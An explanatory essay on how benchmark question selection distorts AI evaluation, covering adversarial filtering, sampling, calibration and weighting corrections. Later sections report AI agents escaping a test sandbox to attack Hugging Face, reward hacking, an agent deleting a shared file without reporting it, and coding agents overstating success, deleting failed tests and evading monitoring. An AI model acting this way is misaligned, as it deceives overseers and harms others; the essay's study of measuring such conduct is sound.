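It is tempting to subtract 4.5% from 40% and attribute the difference of 35.5 points to the choice of questions. But the two tests differ in almost every other respect too:

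| | SimpleQA | ChatGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | At least one of four older OpenAI models failed | Representative of real conversations |
| Task | Supply one short fact | Whatever users ask for |
| Web access | Off | On |
| What counts as an error | A wrong answer to the question | A false claim anywhere in the response |
| Grading | A model compares the answer with the answer key | A model with web access lists the claims and checks them |

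A model's error rate can change several-fold depending on whether we count false claims or the responses that contain them. According to the chart, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response, which implies about 7.5 claims in total. If 4.5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 29% of responses contain at least one false claim. The same model's error rate could therefore be reported as 4.5% (false claims), 29% (responses with any error), or 4.8% (responses with a major error).

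Declining to answer also affects the two tests differently. A model can lower its error rate on SimpleQA by saying that it doesn't know. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%. Its predecessor, o4-mini, was right slightly more often, at 24%, but wrong on 75%, because it almost never declined. In an open-ended conversation, a model can avoid errors without declining, by leaving out facts it is unsure of.

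The grading of the ChatGPT responses is also uncertain. People who independently checked a sample of the claims agreed with the grading model on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is some reason to trust the model's judgments, but a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with error rates between 4% and 13%.

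Comparing each new model's improvement over its predecessor is safer than subtracting one error rate from another. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 13%, from 46% to 40%. On the ChatGPT prompts, false claims fell by 65% and responses with a major false claim fell by 78%. Someone who saw only the SimpleQA results would greatly underestimate the improvement for ChatGPT users.

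The ranking also changed. On SimpleQA, o3 was 8 points more accurate than gpt-5-main and made about as many errors, but on the ChatGPT prompts it was almost twice as likely to give a response with a major false claim.

Web access could explain part of this, since a model that searches well can look up what it has not learned, but it cannot explain all of it. OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking and o3 on open-ended factual prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. These prompts ask for things like detailed accounts of a place or biographies of notable people. With web access off, as on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

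That leaves the selection of the questions and their form, and form probably matters a great deal. A model that writes a biography chooses most of the facts it mentions, so it can improve by choosing them more carefully. SimpleQA asks for one particular fact, often an obscure one, and a model without web access has either learned it or not. OpenAI also says it paid particular attention to complex, open-ended factual prompts when training the GPT-5 models, so larger gains there are unsurprising. No published result isolates the effect of the filter. To do that, OpenAI would need to test the same models on the questions rejected from SimpleQA, with the same scoring.

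The ChatGPT results contain no calibration figures, so they cannot show whether the overconfidence that Wei and colleagues measured on SimpleQA also occurs in ordinary use.

### Test sets built from difficult conversations

A test set can resemble real traffic and still exaggerate how often a model fails. The system card also includes Production Benchmarks, a group of tests that check whether responses break OpenAI's rules on harmful content. OpenAI says the conversations are representative of production data, but that it deliberately made them challenging because recent models were close to perfect on the older tests.

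When OpenAI later added tests on mental health and emotional reliance, it built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It warned that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". The same warning applies to any benchmark that selects cases by failure, though few builders state it so plainly.

The rarer difficult conversations are, the more a test made only of them exaggerates a model's overall failure rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in 1,000 is difficult, and that a model fails 10% of those and 0.01% of the rest. The test would give a failure rate of 10%, while the rate over all conversations would be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

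Improvements on such a test may not fully carry over to all conversations either. If the difficult conversations accounted for half of all failures, and a new model halved those failures but changed nothing else, the test would show a 50% improvement, but failures over all conversations would fall by only 25%.

OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, both on a fixed set of test messages and in real use. The messages resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 on them and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, a fall of 64% (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

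Unlike SimpleQA, this test set gave a good idea of the relative improvement. It was also much closer to the real task, since both measurements concerned the same behaviour in the same kind of conversation. However, OpenAI published only the relative change for real users, so readers can't tell whether sycophancy affected one response in ten or one in 10,000.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In image recognition, classifiers have been compared on old and new test sets with the same task and scoring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They report that classifiers were less accurate on the new images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the drop to noise in how the new images were selected,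 rather than to years of tuning on the old test.

Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new images as clear as the old ones by matching the two sets on *selection frequency*, the share of human annotators who say that an image shows the object named in its label. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then 40% of the new goldfish images should too. The average selection frequencies of the two sets matched.

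The trouble is that nobody can measure selection frequency exactly. With a limited number of annotators, a doubtful image will sometimes get a high figure by luck, and a clear one a low figure. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this can make a matched set harder:

1. Each annotator confirms the label of a clear image with a probability of 90%, and that of a doubtful image with a probability of 60%.
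2. In the original test set, 80% of the images are clear, because its builders had already removed most of the doubtful ones. Among the new candidates, only 30% are clear.
3. Ten annotators look at every image, and the researchers match images that exactly eight of the ten confirmed.
4. A clear image gets exactly eight confirmations 19.4% of the time, and a doubtful one 12.1% of the time.

| Images that eight of ten annotators confirmed | Original set | New set |
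|---|---|---|
| Share that are clear | 86% | 41% |
| Share that fresh annotators would confirm | 86% | 72% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that gets 85% of clear and 55% of doubtful images right | 81% | 67% |

The classifier's accuracy on clear images is the same in both sets, as is its accuracy on doubtful ones. Its score drops 14 points because most of the new images with eight confirmations were doubtful ones that received them by chance. This is another case of regression to the mean, this time in the annotators' judgements, and having new annotators judge the selected images would reveal it.

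This differs from adversarial filtering because the researchers didn't choose images for the new set based on a classifier's failures. The effect on confidence could also be milder, since doubtful images usually look doubtful and a good classifier could lower its confidence on them. But the case shows that researchers can make a test harder even while trying to keep its difficulty constant. A benchmark builder who matches old and new questions by how often a model solved them in a few attempts runs the same risk.

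### Forecasting questions that nobody can answer yet

Forecasting tournaments rule out outcome selection almost completely, because nobody knows the answers when the organisers choose the questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which AI bots compete with professional human forecasters. One of its questions in early 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter.

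The organisers still decide what to ask about, and they may prefer events whose outcome seems uncertain. A good forecaster can allow for this because the selection depends on visible features of the questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from those it was about to give the bots, with some limits on scheduling. It also cancelled 30 of the 327 bot questions after launch, so outcomes could have had a small influence on which questions remained.

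The choice of competitors can also distort a tournament. Metaculus avoided this by choosing the bots for its team by their scores on questions that the professionals did not receive. If it had picked the ten bots with the best scores and then compared those same scores with the professionals', the bots would have looked better than they were, because some would have been lucky.

For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes,

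score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of yes / professionals' probability of yes)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 0 means that the two teams gave the same probability, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season. The last column translates it into the probability that the bots typically gave to what actually happened, as a share of what the professionals gave:

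| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. It doesn't prove equality either, since the statistical test Wilson reports implies a margin of error of about 6 points in each direction. People still held the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

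These scores measure calibration only indirectly, because they depend on how well informed a forecaster is as well as on whether it gives honest probabilities. But overconfidence lowers them sharply. If one team gave 90% to events that happened half the time and the other gave 50%, the first would score −51 on average. A grossly overconfident team could hardly come within a point of good professionals unless it also knew much more than they did.

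There is some direct evidence that the bots were miscalibrated. For two earlier seasons, Metaculus fitted a standard correction to their probabilities, which lowered their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so the improvement is real but modest. The figure does not show whether the bots had been overconfident or underconfident.

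The contrast with Humanity's Last Exam is large. Nine of the ten most successful independent bot makers who answered a survey about the spring tournament had used GPT-5.4, whose Pro version has a calibration error of 38% on the exam. However, their bots also searched the news, and many averaged several forecasts or adjusted the probabilities afterwards. Combining ten bots into a team also moderates extreme forecasts. The result shows that developers can use these models to build systems that give useful probabilities about unselected questions, but a model simply asked for its confidence, without these additions, could be much worse calibrated than the team.

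Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also puts AI systems about level with the best people, in this case superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Metaculus's comparison is stronger because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

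### Epoch AI's own work

Models do not always do better on everyday tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard. The six included the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

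*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests in more detail. The leading models then, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They could not necessarily do 65% of the work, because every piece would have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mainly the easier criteria.

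In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information, while a staff designer made a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

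A question with a short, checkable answer would not have revealed either mistake. Hong and colleagues point out that most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Both can make a model look more useful than it is. Choosing questions because models failed them lowers scores, but including only easily graded tasks can raise them, so a filtered benchmark may understate or overstate how well a model does real work.

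Epoch AI's tasks come from one small organisation whose staff analyse AI, and its employees chose which of their tasks to include, so they are not a random sample of office work. Model failure also played some part in the selection. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could now usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. Removing it made it more likely that every model would fall short on all the remaining tasks. If the task had stayed, with a score of 100% and the same weight as each of the five remaining categories, Fable 5.1's average would have been about 71% instead of 65%.

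## Which tasks should a test represent?

A benchmark can test a model on ordinary tasks instead of tasks chosen because models fail them, but "ordinary" could mean the requests people send the model today, the tasks that make up a job, or the tasks that a future deployment will bring. The same model can be underconfident on one of these sets and overconfident on another. Unusual tasks are also needed to answer some questions, such as whether a model will ever do something rare but disastrous.

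### Two random samples with different results

Psychologists faced this problem after they began drawing test questions at random, as Brunswik recommended. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig describe an experiment in which students in Salzburg judged which of two American cities had more inhabitants. Ten students got cities drawn at random from all those with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and another ten got cities drawn from those with more than 400,000.

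| Cities drawn from | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with more than 200,000 inhabitants | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| All with more than 400,000 inhabitants | 73.6% | 61.5% | 12.1 points |

Both samples follow Brunswik's rule, since each is a random sample from a clearly defined set. The students relied heavily on whether they had heard of a city. When they recognised only one of the two, the recognised city was the larger in 77% of pairs from the wider set but only 69% from the narrower one. They recognised more of the big cities, which probably raised their confidence in the set where recognition was a worse guide.

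Each group had only ten students, but the researcher found the same contrast in another forty, choosing their city pairs based on which cities they recognised. Their overconfidence was 9 to 10 points on the big cities and about zero on the wider set.

Hoffrage had also worked on the 1991 study of German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. When only one city in a pair had a top-league football team, that city was the larger one about 90% of the time. Among cities with more than 300,000 inhabitants, the figure is only 65%. Hoffrage and his co-authors had not noticed this when they designed the study. With the higher cut-off, the same students might well have looked overconfident.

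Hoffrage and Hertwig admit that they don't know how to identify the right set to sample from. For example, a random sample of the 83 largest German cities misrepresents both the ten largest and the 500 largest. They suggest working around this by using a small set that researchers can cover completely, such as all African states, or by counting how often people come across things in newspapers and mail. Researchers can also sample what a person encounters during the day, as Brunswik did when he stopped a student at random moments. An AI evaluator could similarly use every request that a help desk closed in a month, or interrupt office workers at random and give the model whatever they are working on.

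### Requests, jobs and future deployments

The following example uses invented figures to show how much the choice of tasks can matter. A model's confidence and accuracy on each of three kinds of task stay the same, and only the mix changes.

| Kind of task | Confidence | Accuracy | Share of today's requests | Share of a job's working hours | Share of future tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 85% | 95% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
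| Data analysis | 80% | 80% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Long projects | 75% | 45% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| *Overconfidence on the mix* | | | *−6.5 points* | *6 points* | *17 points* |

Each of the three results is correct for its own mix of tasks. Nobody selected tasks by outcome, so the differences come from a real fault in the model. Its confidence varies by only 10 points while its accuracy varies by 50. On a mix of three quick questions to every long project, its average overconfidence would be zero, because its errors in confidence on the two kinds of task would cancel out.

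Requests are the easiest of the three to sample, because companies log them. To sample a job, a researcher has to decide how to weight its tasks. Someone who writes ten two-minute emails and one four-hour report spends 92% of that time on the report, but ten of the eleven tasks are emails. There is no record of future tasks yet. A company can sample tasks from a trial, though people who volunteer for trials may use a model differently from those who have to use it later.

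### Users choose requests by what they expect to work

Logged requests are a selected sample too. Bowman and Dahl point out that the questions people naturally ask a product are limited by what they think it can do. If a model keeps failing at a task, people stop asking it to do that task. Logged requests therefore tend to overstate how well a model would do on everything its users would like help with, whereas keeping only the questions a model fails understates it.

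This selection can also hide progress, because users send harder requests once they learn that a model can handle them. Suppose a new model is better than the old one at both easy and hard requests:

| Model | Accuracy on easy requests | Accuracy on hard requests | What users send | Accuracy on all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 20% | 95% easy, 5% hard | 86.5% |
| New | 95% | 60% | 60% easy, 40% hard | 81% |

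On the old mix of requests, the new model would have scored 93%. Someone comparing only the success rates in the logs would conclude it was worse.

Natural data is also inefficient for testing some skills. Bowman and Dahl give the example of working out which words in a text refer to the same thing. Any ordinary text could supply the questions, but many of the answers depend mainly on knowing facts about the world, so the test would be a poor measure of progress in understanding language.

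### How benchmark builders choose tasks

Few benchmark builders choose tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024 for *construct validity*, the degree to which a test score is good evidence about the ability the builders claim to measure. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and 7.0% used only that method. Another 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

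These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies run on their own traffic and never publish at conferences. Even the benchmarks in the 17.1% may not match any natural distribution. One of them takes informal passages from a database of scientific papers and asks models to rewrite them in academic prose. Those passages may have little in common with the ones people ask models to rewrite.

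Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics contest, as an example of a problem that can arise when benchmark builders reuse a convenient source. The contest doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on these questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

They recommend random sampling, or stratified sampling, in which the builder divides the tasks into kinds and draws from each. They also advise adding items that test known weaknesses, for example by asking the same question in several wordings. This targets failure only mildly, because the builder picks a type of question known to cause trouble but keeps all the items of that type, including those that models get right.

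### The case for testing on failures

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no examples. A tester would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault once. If the tester can identify a type of conversation in which the fault occurs one time in 20, 59 of those conversations give the same chance. Developers need examples of the fault to repair it, and they learn little from thousands of conversations that went well.

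Average reliability can also be misleading when some errors cost far more than others. Suppose model A gets 2% of requests wrong and each error costs $10 to fix. Model B gets only 1% wrong, but 1 in 100 of its errors deletes data worth $50,000, while the rest cost $10 each. On average, errors then cost $0.20 per request with A and about $5.10 with B. Most evaluators would still choose B, because a random test of 1,000 requests would find about 20 errors for A and 10 for B, with less than a 10% chance of including a deletion.

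*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One such incident would hardly change an average over millions of ordinary tasks, but a developer would want to know about it before releasing the model.

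Targeted tests are also better at separating strong competitors, which is why benchmark builders discard easy items. A simulation that Hoffrage and Hertwig describe shows the same effect without filtering by failure. It compared two strategies for judging which of two German cities is larger. One chooses the city whose name is familiar and guesses if both or neither are. The other does the same, but if both are familiar it uses how quickly each name comes to mind. On pairs from the ten largest cities, the second strategy was right 70% of the time and the first 62%. On pairs from the 83 largest, the second was only 1 percentage point ahead, because most pairs included at least one unfamiliar name and the strategies then gave the same answers.

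The 1-point gap is the relevant one for someone who has to judge cities of all sizes. A researcher who wants to know which strategy people use would learn more from the ten largest cities, because the two strategies disagree more often there.

### What a failure filter leaves out

Bowman and Dahl agree that benchmarks need to be much harder, much larger, or both. But they object to keeping only the examples that an adversary model gets wrong, because this removes tests of necessary skills that the model has already mastered.

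For example, suppose a reading test has 500 questions that depend on understanding negation and 500 that require arithmetic. The adversary answers all the negation questions correctly and 60% of the arithmetic ones. The filter keeps the 200 questions it got wrong, all of which require arithmetic. A new model then answers half of the negation questions and 70% of the arithmetic ones correctly. If its arithmetic errors are unrelated to the adversary's, it scores 70% on the filtered benchmark, where the adversary's recorded answers score 0%. On the original 1,000 questions, the new model scores 60% and the adversary 80%. The filtered benchmark doesn't measure the new model's weakness on negation because it has no negation questions left.

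An adversarially filtered benchmark also gives researchers a reason to build models that differ from the adversary, the model used to filter the examples, without being better. Bowman and Dahl suggest that researchers could exploit this by training a new model only on data the adversary never saw, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less. The new model could then move up the leaderboard without making fewer errors overall.

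They want to keep adversarial testing, but as occasional organised contests alongside frequent tests on a conventional benchmark. In a contest, people try to find valid questions that each system gets wrong, and the result is how hard each system was to defeat. This is fairer than a fixed set of one model's failures, because every system faces questions written against it.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions that come close to this idea, although they test for harmful behaviour rather than gaps in language understanding. Participants try to make anonymous models break their safety rules. Hiding the models' names makes it harder for participants to concentrate on a model they expect to be weak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in the November 2026 round, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least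 resistant. These rates depend on the participants' skill and persistence, so they are not the rates at which ordinary users would see harmful answers.

### What a cheating rate measures

The same tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, also measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that satisfies a task's checks without doing what the task was for. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

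Gray Swan describes the scenarios as "ordinary tasks". Its researchers write them and keep them private so that they don't end up in training data. Scenarios written by researchers are not a random sample of what people ask agents to do, and the tracker's overview gives no rule for which ones to include. If the researchers also favoured scenarios in which earlier models had cheated, those models and closely related ones would be at a disadvantage, as some models were in the grammar test with five adversaries.

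Even so, the largest difference between models is too big for a few unlucky scenarios to explain. Each model's cheating rate is the average of its rates in the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can add at most 4 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate was 62.8%, so it must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 0.8%, which a model would get by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others.

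Smaller differences are much less certain. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 4.1%, about what a model would get if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others. Replacing that scenario could bring such a model close to 0%. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, is uncertain. The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

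None of these rates shows how often a model cheats in use, which also depends on how often it gets the chance:

cheating rate in use = Σ (share of tasks of kind k) × (cheating rate on tasks of kind k)

If one task in 50 offered an opportunity to cheat like those in the scenarios, and models never cheated on the others, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 1.3% of all tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra on 0.016%. If only one task in 5,000 did, both rates would be a hundred times lower. The 78-fold difference between the two models would remain only if real opportunities resembled the ones Gray Swan wrote.

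Some tests deliberately give agents opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect whether an agent takes one. This means people or other models don't have to judge whether an agent cheated. However, the test measures how often agents cheat when a shortcut is available, and its designers determine how often one is available.

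Estimating how often models misbehave in use requires records of real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. These figures are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the behaviours, the models and the units counted differ. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that published the study, so they don't represent all coding work.

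Counts of cheating also depend on how well researchers detect it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its counts as lower bounds because the model it uses to review agents' actions may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

A test of this kind may still be a useful warning even if the opportunities to cheat that it contains are rare. Cawley (2026) gives the reason in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites some evidence for this from research that Anthropic published in August 2026. Models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. That supports treating a rate of 62.8% as a reason to investigate a model before giving it important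 work, but a company cannot use the rate to predict how many of its agents' tasks will go wrong.

### Choosing a sample for the question

The best sample depends on what someone wants to find out:

| Question | Suitable sample | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Average reliability:* how often does the model succeed in this setting? | Random tasks from records of that setting, weighted by number, time or cost to suit the decision | Users have already left out tasks they expect to fail, and rare faults seldom appear |
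| *Worst case:* what serious failures can occur? | Situations in which failure would be costly, and attacks written against the model in question | The failure rate is not a frequency in use, and finding no failure doesn't prove there is none |
| *Progress:* are models getting better? | A fixed set chosen in advance, from tasks that models already do well to tasks that none can do | Models may train on the tasks or reach the maximum score, and the set may stop resembling what people need |
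| *Ranking:* which model is better? | The same random tasks for every model, with extra difficult ones chosen by visible features, or a contest with equal effort against each model | The ranking may change with a different mix of tasks, and small gaps require many tasks |

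## Can scores from a filtered benchmark be corrected?

Researchers can estimate a model's score on the full pool from a filtered benchmark if the builder kept a random sample of the questions that the adversary model answered correctly and recorded what fraction of those questions the sample contained. Otherwise they have to rely on assumptions about how difficult the questions are, and those assumptions don't hold for the models whose failures determined which questions stayed.

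### Weighting questions by their chance of selection

In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, the adversary answers 750 correctly. The builder keeps all 250 failures and a random 30 of the successes. The adversary's recorded accuracy on these 280 questions is 30/280, or 10.7%.

Each success had a 30 in 750 chance of staying in the benchmark, or 1 in 25. *Inverse-probability weighting* counts every question as one divided by its chance of selection, so a surviving success counts as 25 questions and a failure as one:

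weighted accuracy = (30 × 25) / (30 × 25 + 250 × 1) = 750 / 1,000 = 75%

For any pool of N questions,

estimated pool score = (1/N) × Σ (score on question i / πᵢ)

where πᵢ is question i's chance of selection and the sum runs over the questions in the benchmark. A success with a 1 in 25 chance would be missing from 24 out of 25 such benchmarks and count 25 times in the other, so on average it counts once.

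The same weights restore the calibration curve, because they reverse the selection formula at every confidence level. If 18 of the 30 successes had a confidence of 0.9 and 12 had 0.6, as one would expect on average, the result is:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 50 | 26% | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| 0.6 | 12 | 200 | 6% | 300 / 500 = 60% |

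Mean confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.75, and the apparent overconfidence of 57 points disappears.

If a model really is overconfident on the pool, its weighted score will still reflect that error, as an example from medicine shows. To study a rare disease cheaply, researchers often keep every patient who developed it but only a sample of those who did not. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, drew such samples from a Dutch population study to check a model that predicts breast cancer. In the full study, 1.69 times as many women developed cancer as the model predicted. The samples gave a ratio of 18.38 without weights and 1.68 with them.

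### Why 30 questions carry most of the uncertainty

Each question has the same weight whichever model is tested, so the weights also work for models that had no part in the filtering. Model B from the earlier example answers 75% of the pool correctly and shares 150 of the adversary's 250 failures. On the benchmark, Model B correctly answers 100 of the questions the adversary got wrong and, on average, 26 of the 30 the adversary got right. Its unweighted score is 45%, and its weighted score is (26 × 25 + 100) / 1,000, or 75%.

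However, a different random draw of 30 successes might have included 24 or 28 that B gets right. Each of these 30 questions moves B's weighted score by 2.5 points, while each of the 250 failures moves it by 0.1. The typical chance error in the score is 4.6 points. A plain random sample of about 80 questions from the pool would be just as precise.

The calibration curve is also unstable. If the draw included 21 successes at 0.9 confidence and 9 at 0.6, which would not be unusual, the adversary's weighted accuracy at 0.6 would be 53%. The adversary would then look overconfident by 7 points at a level where it is perfectly calibrated.

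A different split of the 280 questions would give better estimates. The most precise average comes from Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. For B, this means about 190 questions that the adversary answers correctly and 90 that it doesn't. The typical error would then be 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 for a random sample of 280. But a builder who wants nearly all of the questions to be hard has to accept a less precise estimate for the pool.

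### When the pool score is lost

If the builder keeps none of the questions the adversary got right, weighting can't correct B's score. B got 100 of the adversary's 250 failures right, but it might have answered all or none of the missing 750 questions correctly, so its accuracy on the pool could be anywhere from 10% to 85%. We could still calculate the adversary's accuracy as 75%, since it failed 250 of the 1,000 questions, but we couldn't calculate its calibration without knowing how confident it was on the other 750.

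Weighting is also impossible if some successes survive but the builder did not record the selection rate. The 30 successes could represent very different pools:

| Share of successes kept | Successes in the pool | Adversary's accuracy on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 60 | 19% |
| 1 in 25 | 750 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 92% |

Choosing 30 successes by hand because they look typical does not solve the problem, since each question's chance of selection is unknown. Humanity's Last Exam comes close to having no successes, because a question with an exact answer was eligible only if every filtering model got it wrong.

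### Active testing

A tester can also favour informative questions from the start and correct for it, as long as chance plays a part in the selection and the tester knows the probabilities. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed this approach for cases where answer keys are expensive, for instance because an expert has to supply each one. It works as follows:

1. A second model, the *surrogate*, estimates how large the tested model's error is likely to be on each unlabelled item.
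2. The tester draws an item at random, giving items with larger expected errors a higher chance.
3. An expert labels the item, and the tester records the model's actual error on it.
4. The tester repeats this until the budget runs out, then averages the errors using weights.

If the pool has N items and the budget allows M labels, the weight of the m-th item drawn is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

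where q is the probability with which that draw picked the item. If all remaining items had an equal chance, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An item with twice that chance gets a weight of about a half, provided the pool is large and the budget small. Without such weights, Kossen and colleagues warn, choosing the items a model is least sure about will tend to exaggerate its errors, especially if the model is overconfident.

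Ideally, a tester would draw items in proportion to the model's true error on each, and a single label would then give the model's exact average error. With right-or-wrong scoring, this means drawing only questions the model fails, as an adversarial filter does. But the weight needed to correct the score would then depend on how many questions the model fails, which is what the tester wants to find out. The sample would also suit only that model, since other models may fail questions that had no chance of selection. Kossen and colleagues give every item a minimum chance of selection, which also limits how large a weight can become.

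In tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. Using one classifier's own uncertainty as the surrogate gave worse results than random sampling. That uncertainty cannot reveal the mistakes the classifier is sure about.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models. A small surrogate given only a few labelled examples could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. Estimation errors were typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling. The method failed for one model on a set of film-review sentences, a failure they traced to wrong labels. The problem disappeared when they removed 136 sentences on which the model had done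 especially badly. Two-thirds of these had wrong labels, but the rest were presumably the model's own mistakes. Deleting such items without checking their labels would again select items by outcome and would bias the score in the model's favour.

The savings were smaller for newer models that write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that the earlier weighting did no better than random sampling when models answer this way. If a question is easy for the surrogate but the tested model gets it wrong, it is rarely drawn but gets a huge weight when it is, so it can dominate the result. They instead ran the surrogate ten times on every question, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and sampled at random within each group, taking at least one question from each. This needed 22.9%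 fewer labels on average than random sampling.

### Dangerous lane changes

People who test self-driving cars face an extreme version of the sampling problem, because crashes are so rare. In the United States in 2013, there was one police-reported crash for every 530,000 miles or so of driving, and one fatal crash for every 99 million. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, made dangerous situations more common in a simulation and then corrected for it:

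1. They took about 174,000 lane changes by human drivers in Michigan in which the gap to the car behind was closing, and used them to model how often another car cuts in at a given speed, distance and time to collision.
2. They skewed these frequencies towards short distances and times, and searched step by step for the skew that would give the most precise estimate.
3. They simulated how an automated car would respond to lane changes drawn from the skewed model.
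4. They multiplied each crash by the real frequency of its circumstances divided by their frequency in the simulation.

In an invented example, very tight gaps occur in one lane change in 10,000 on the road but one in 10 in the simulation. Each simulated crash in such a gap counts as 0.0001 / 0.1, or a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated lane changes produce 20 crashes, all in tight gaps, the raw crash rate is 2% and the corrected rate is 0.002%.

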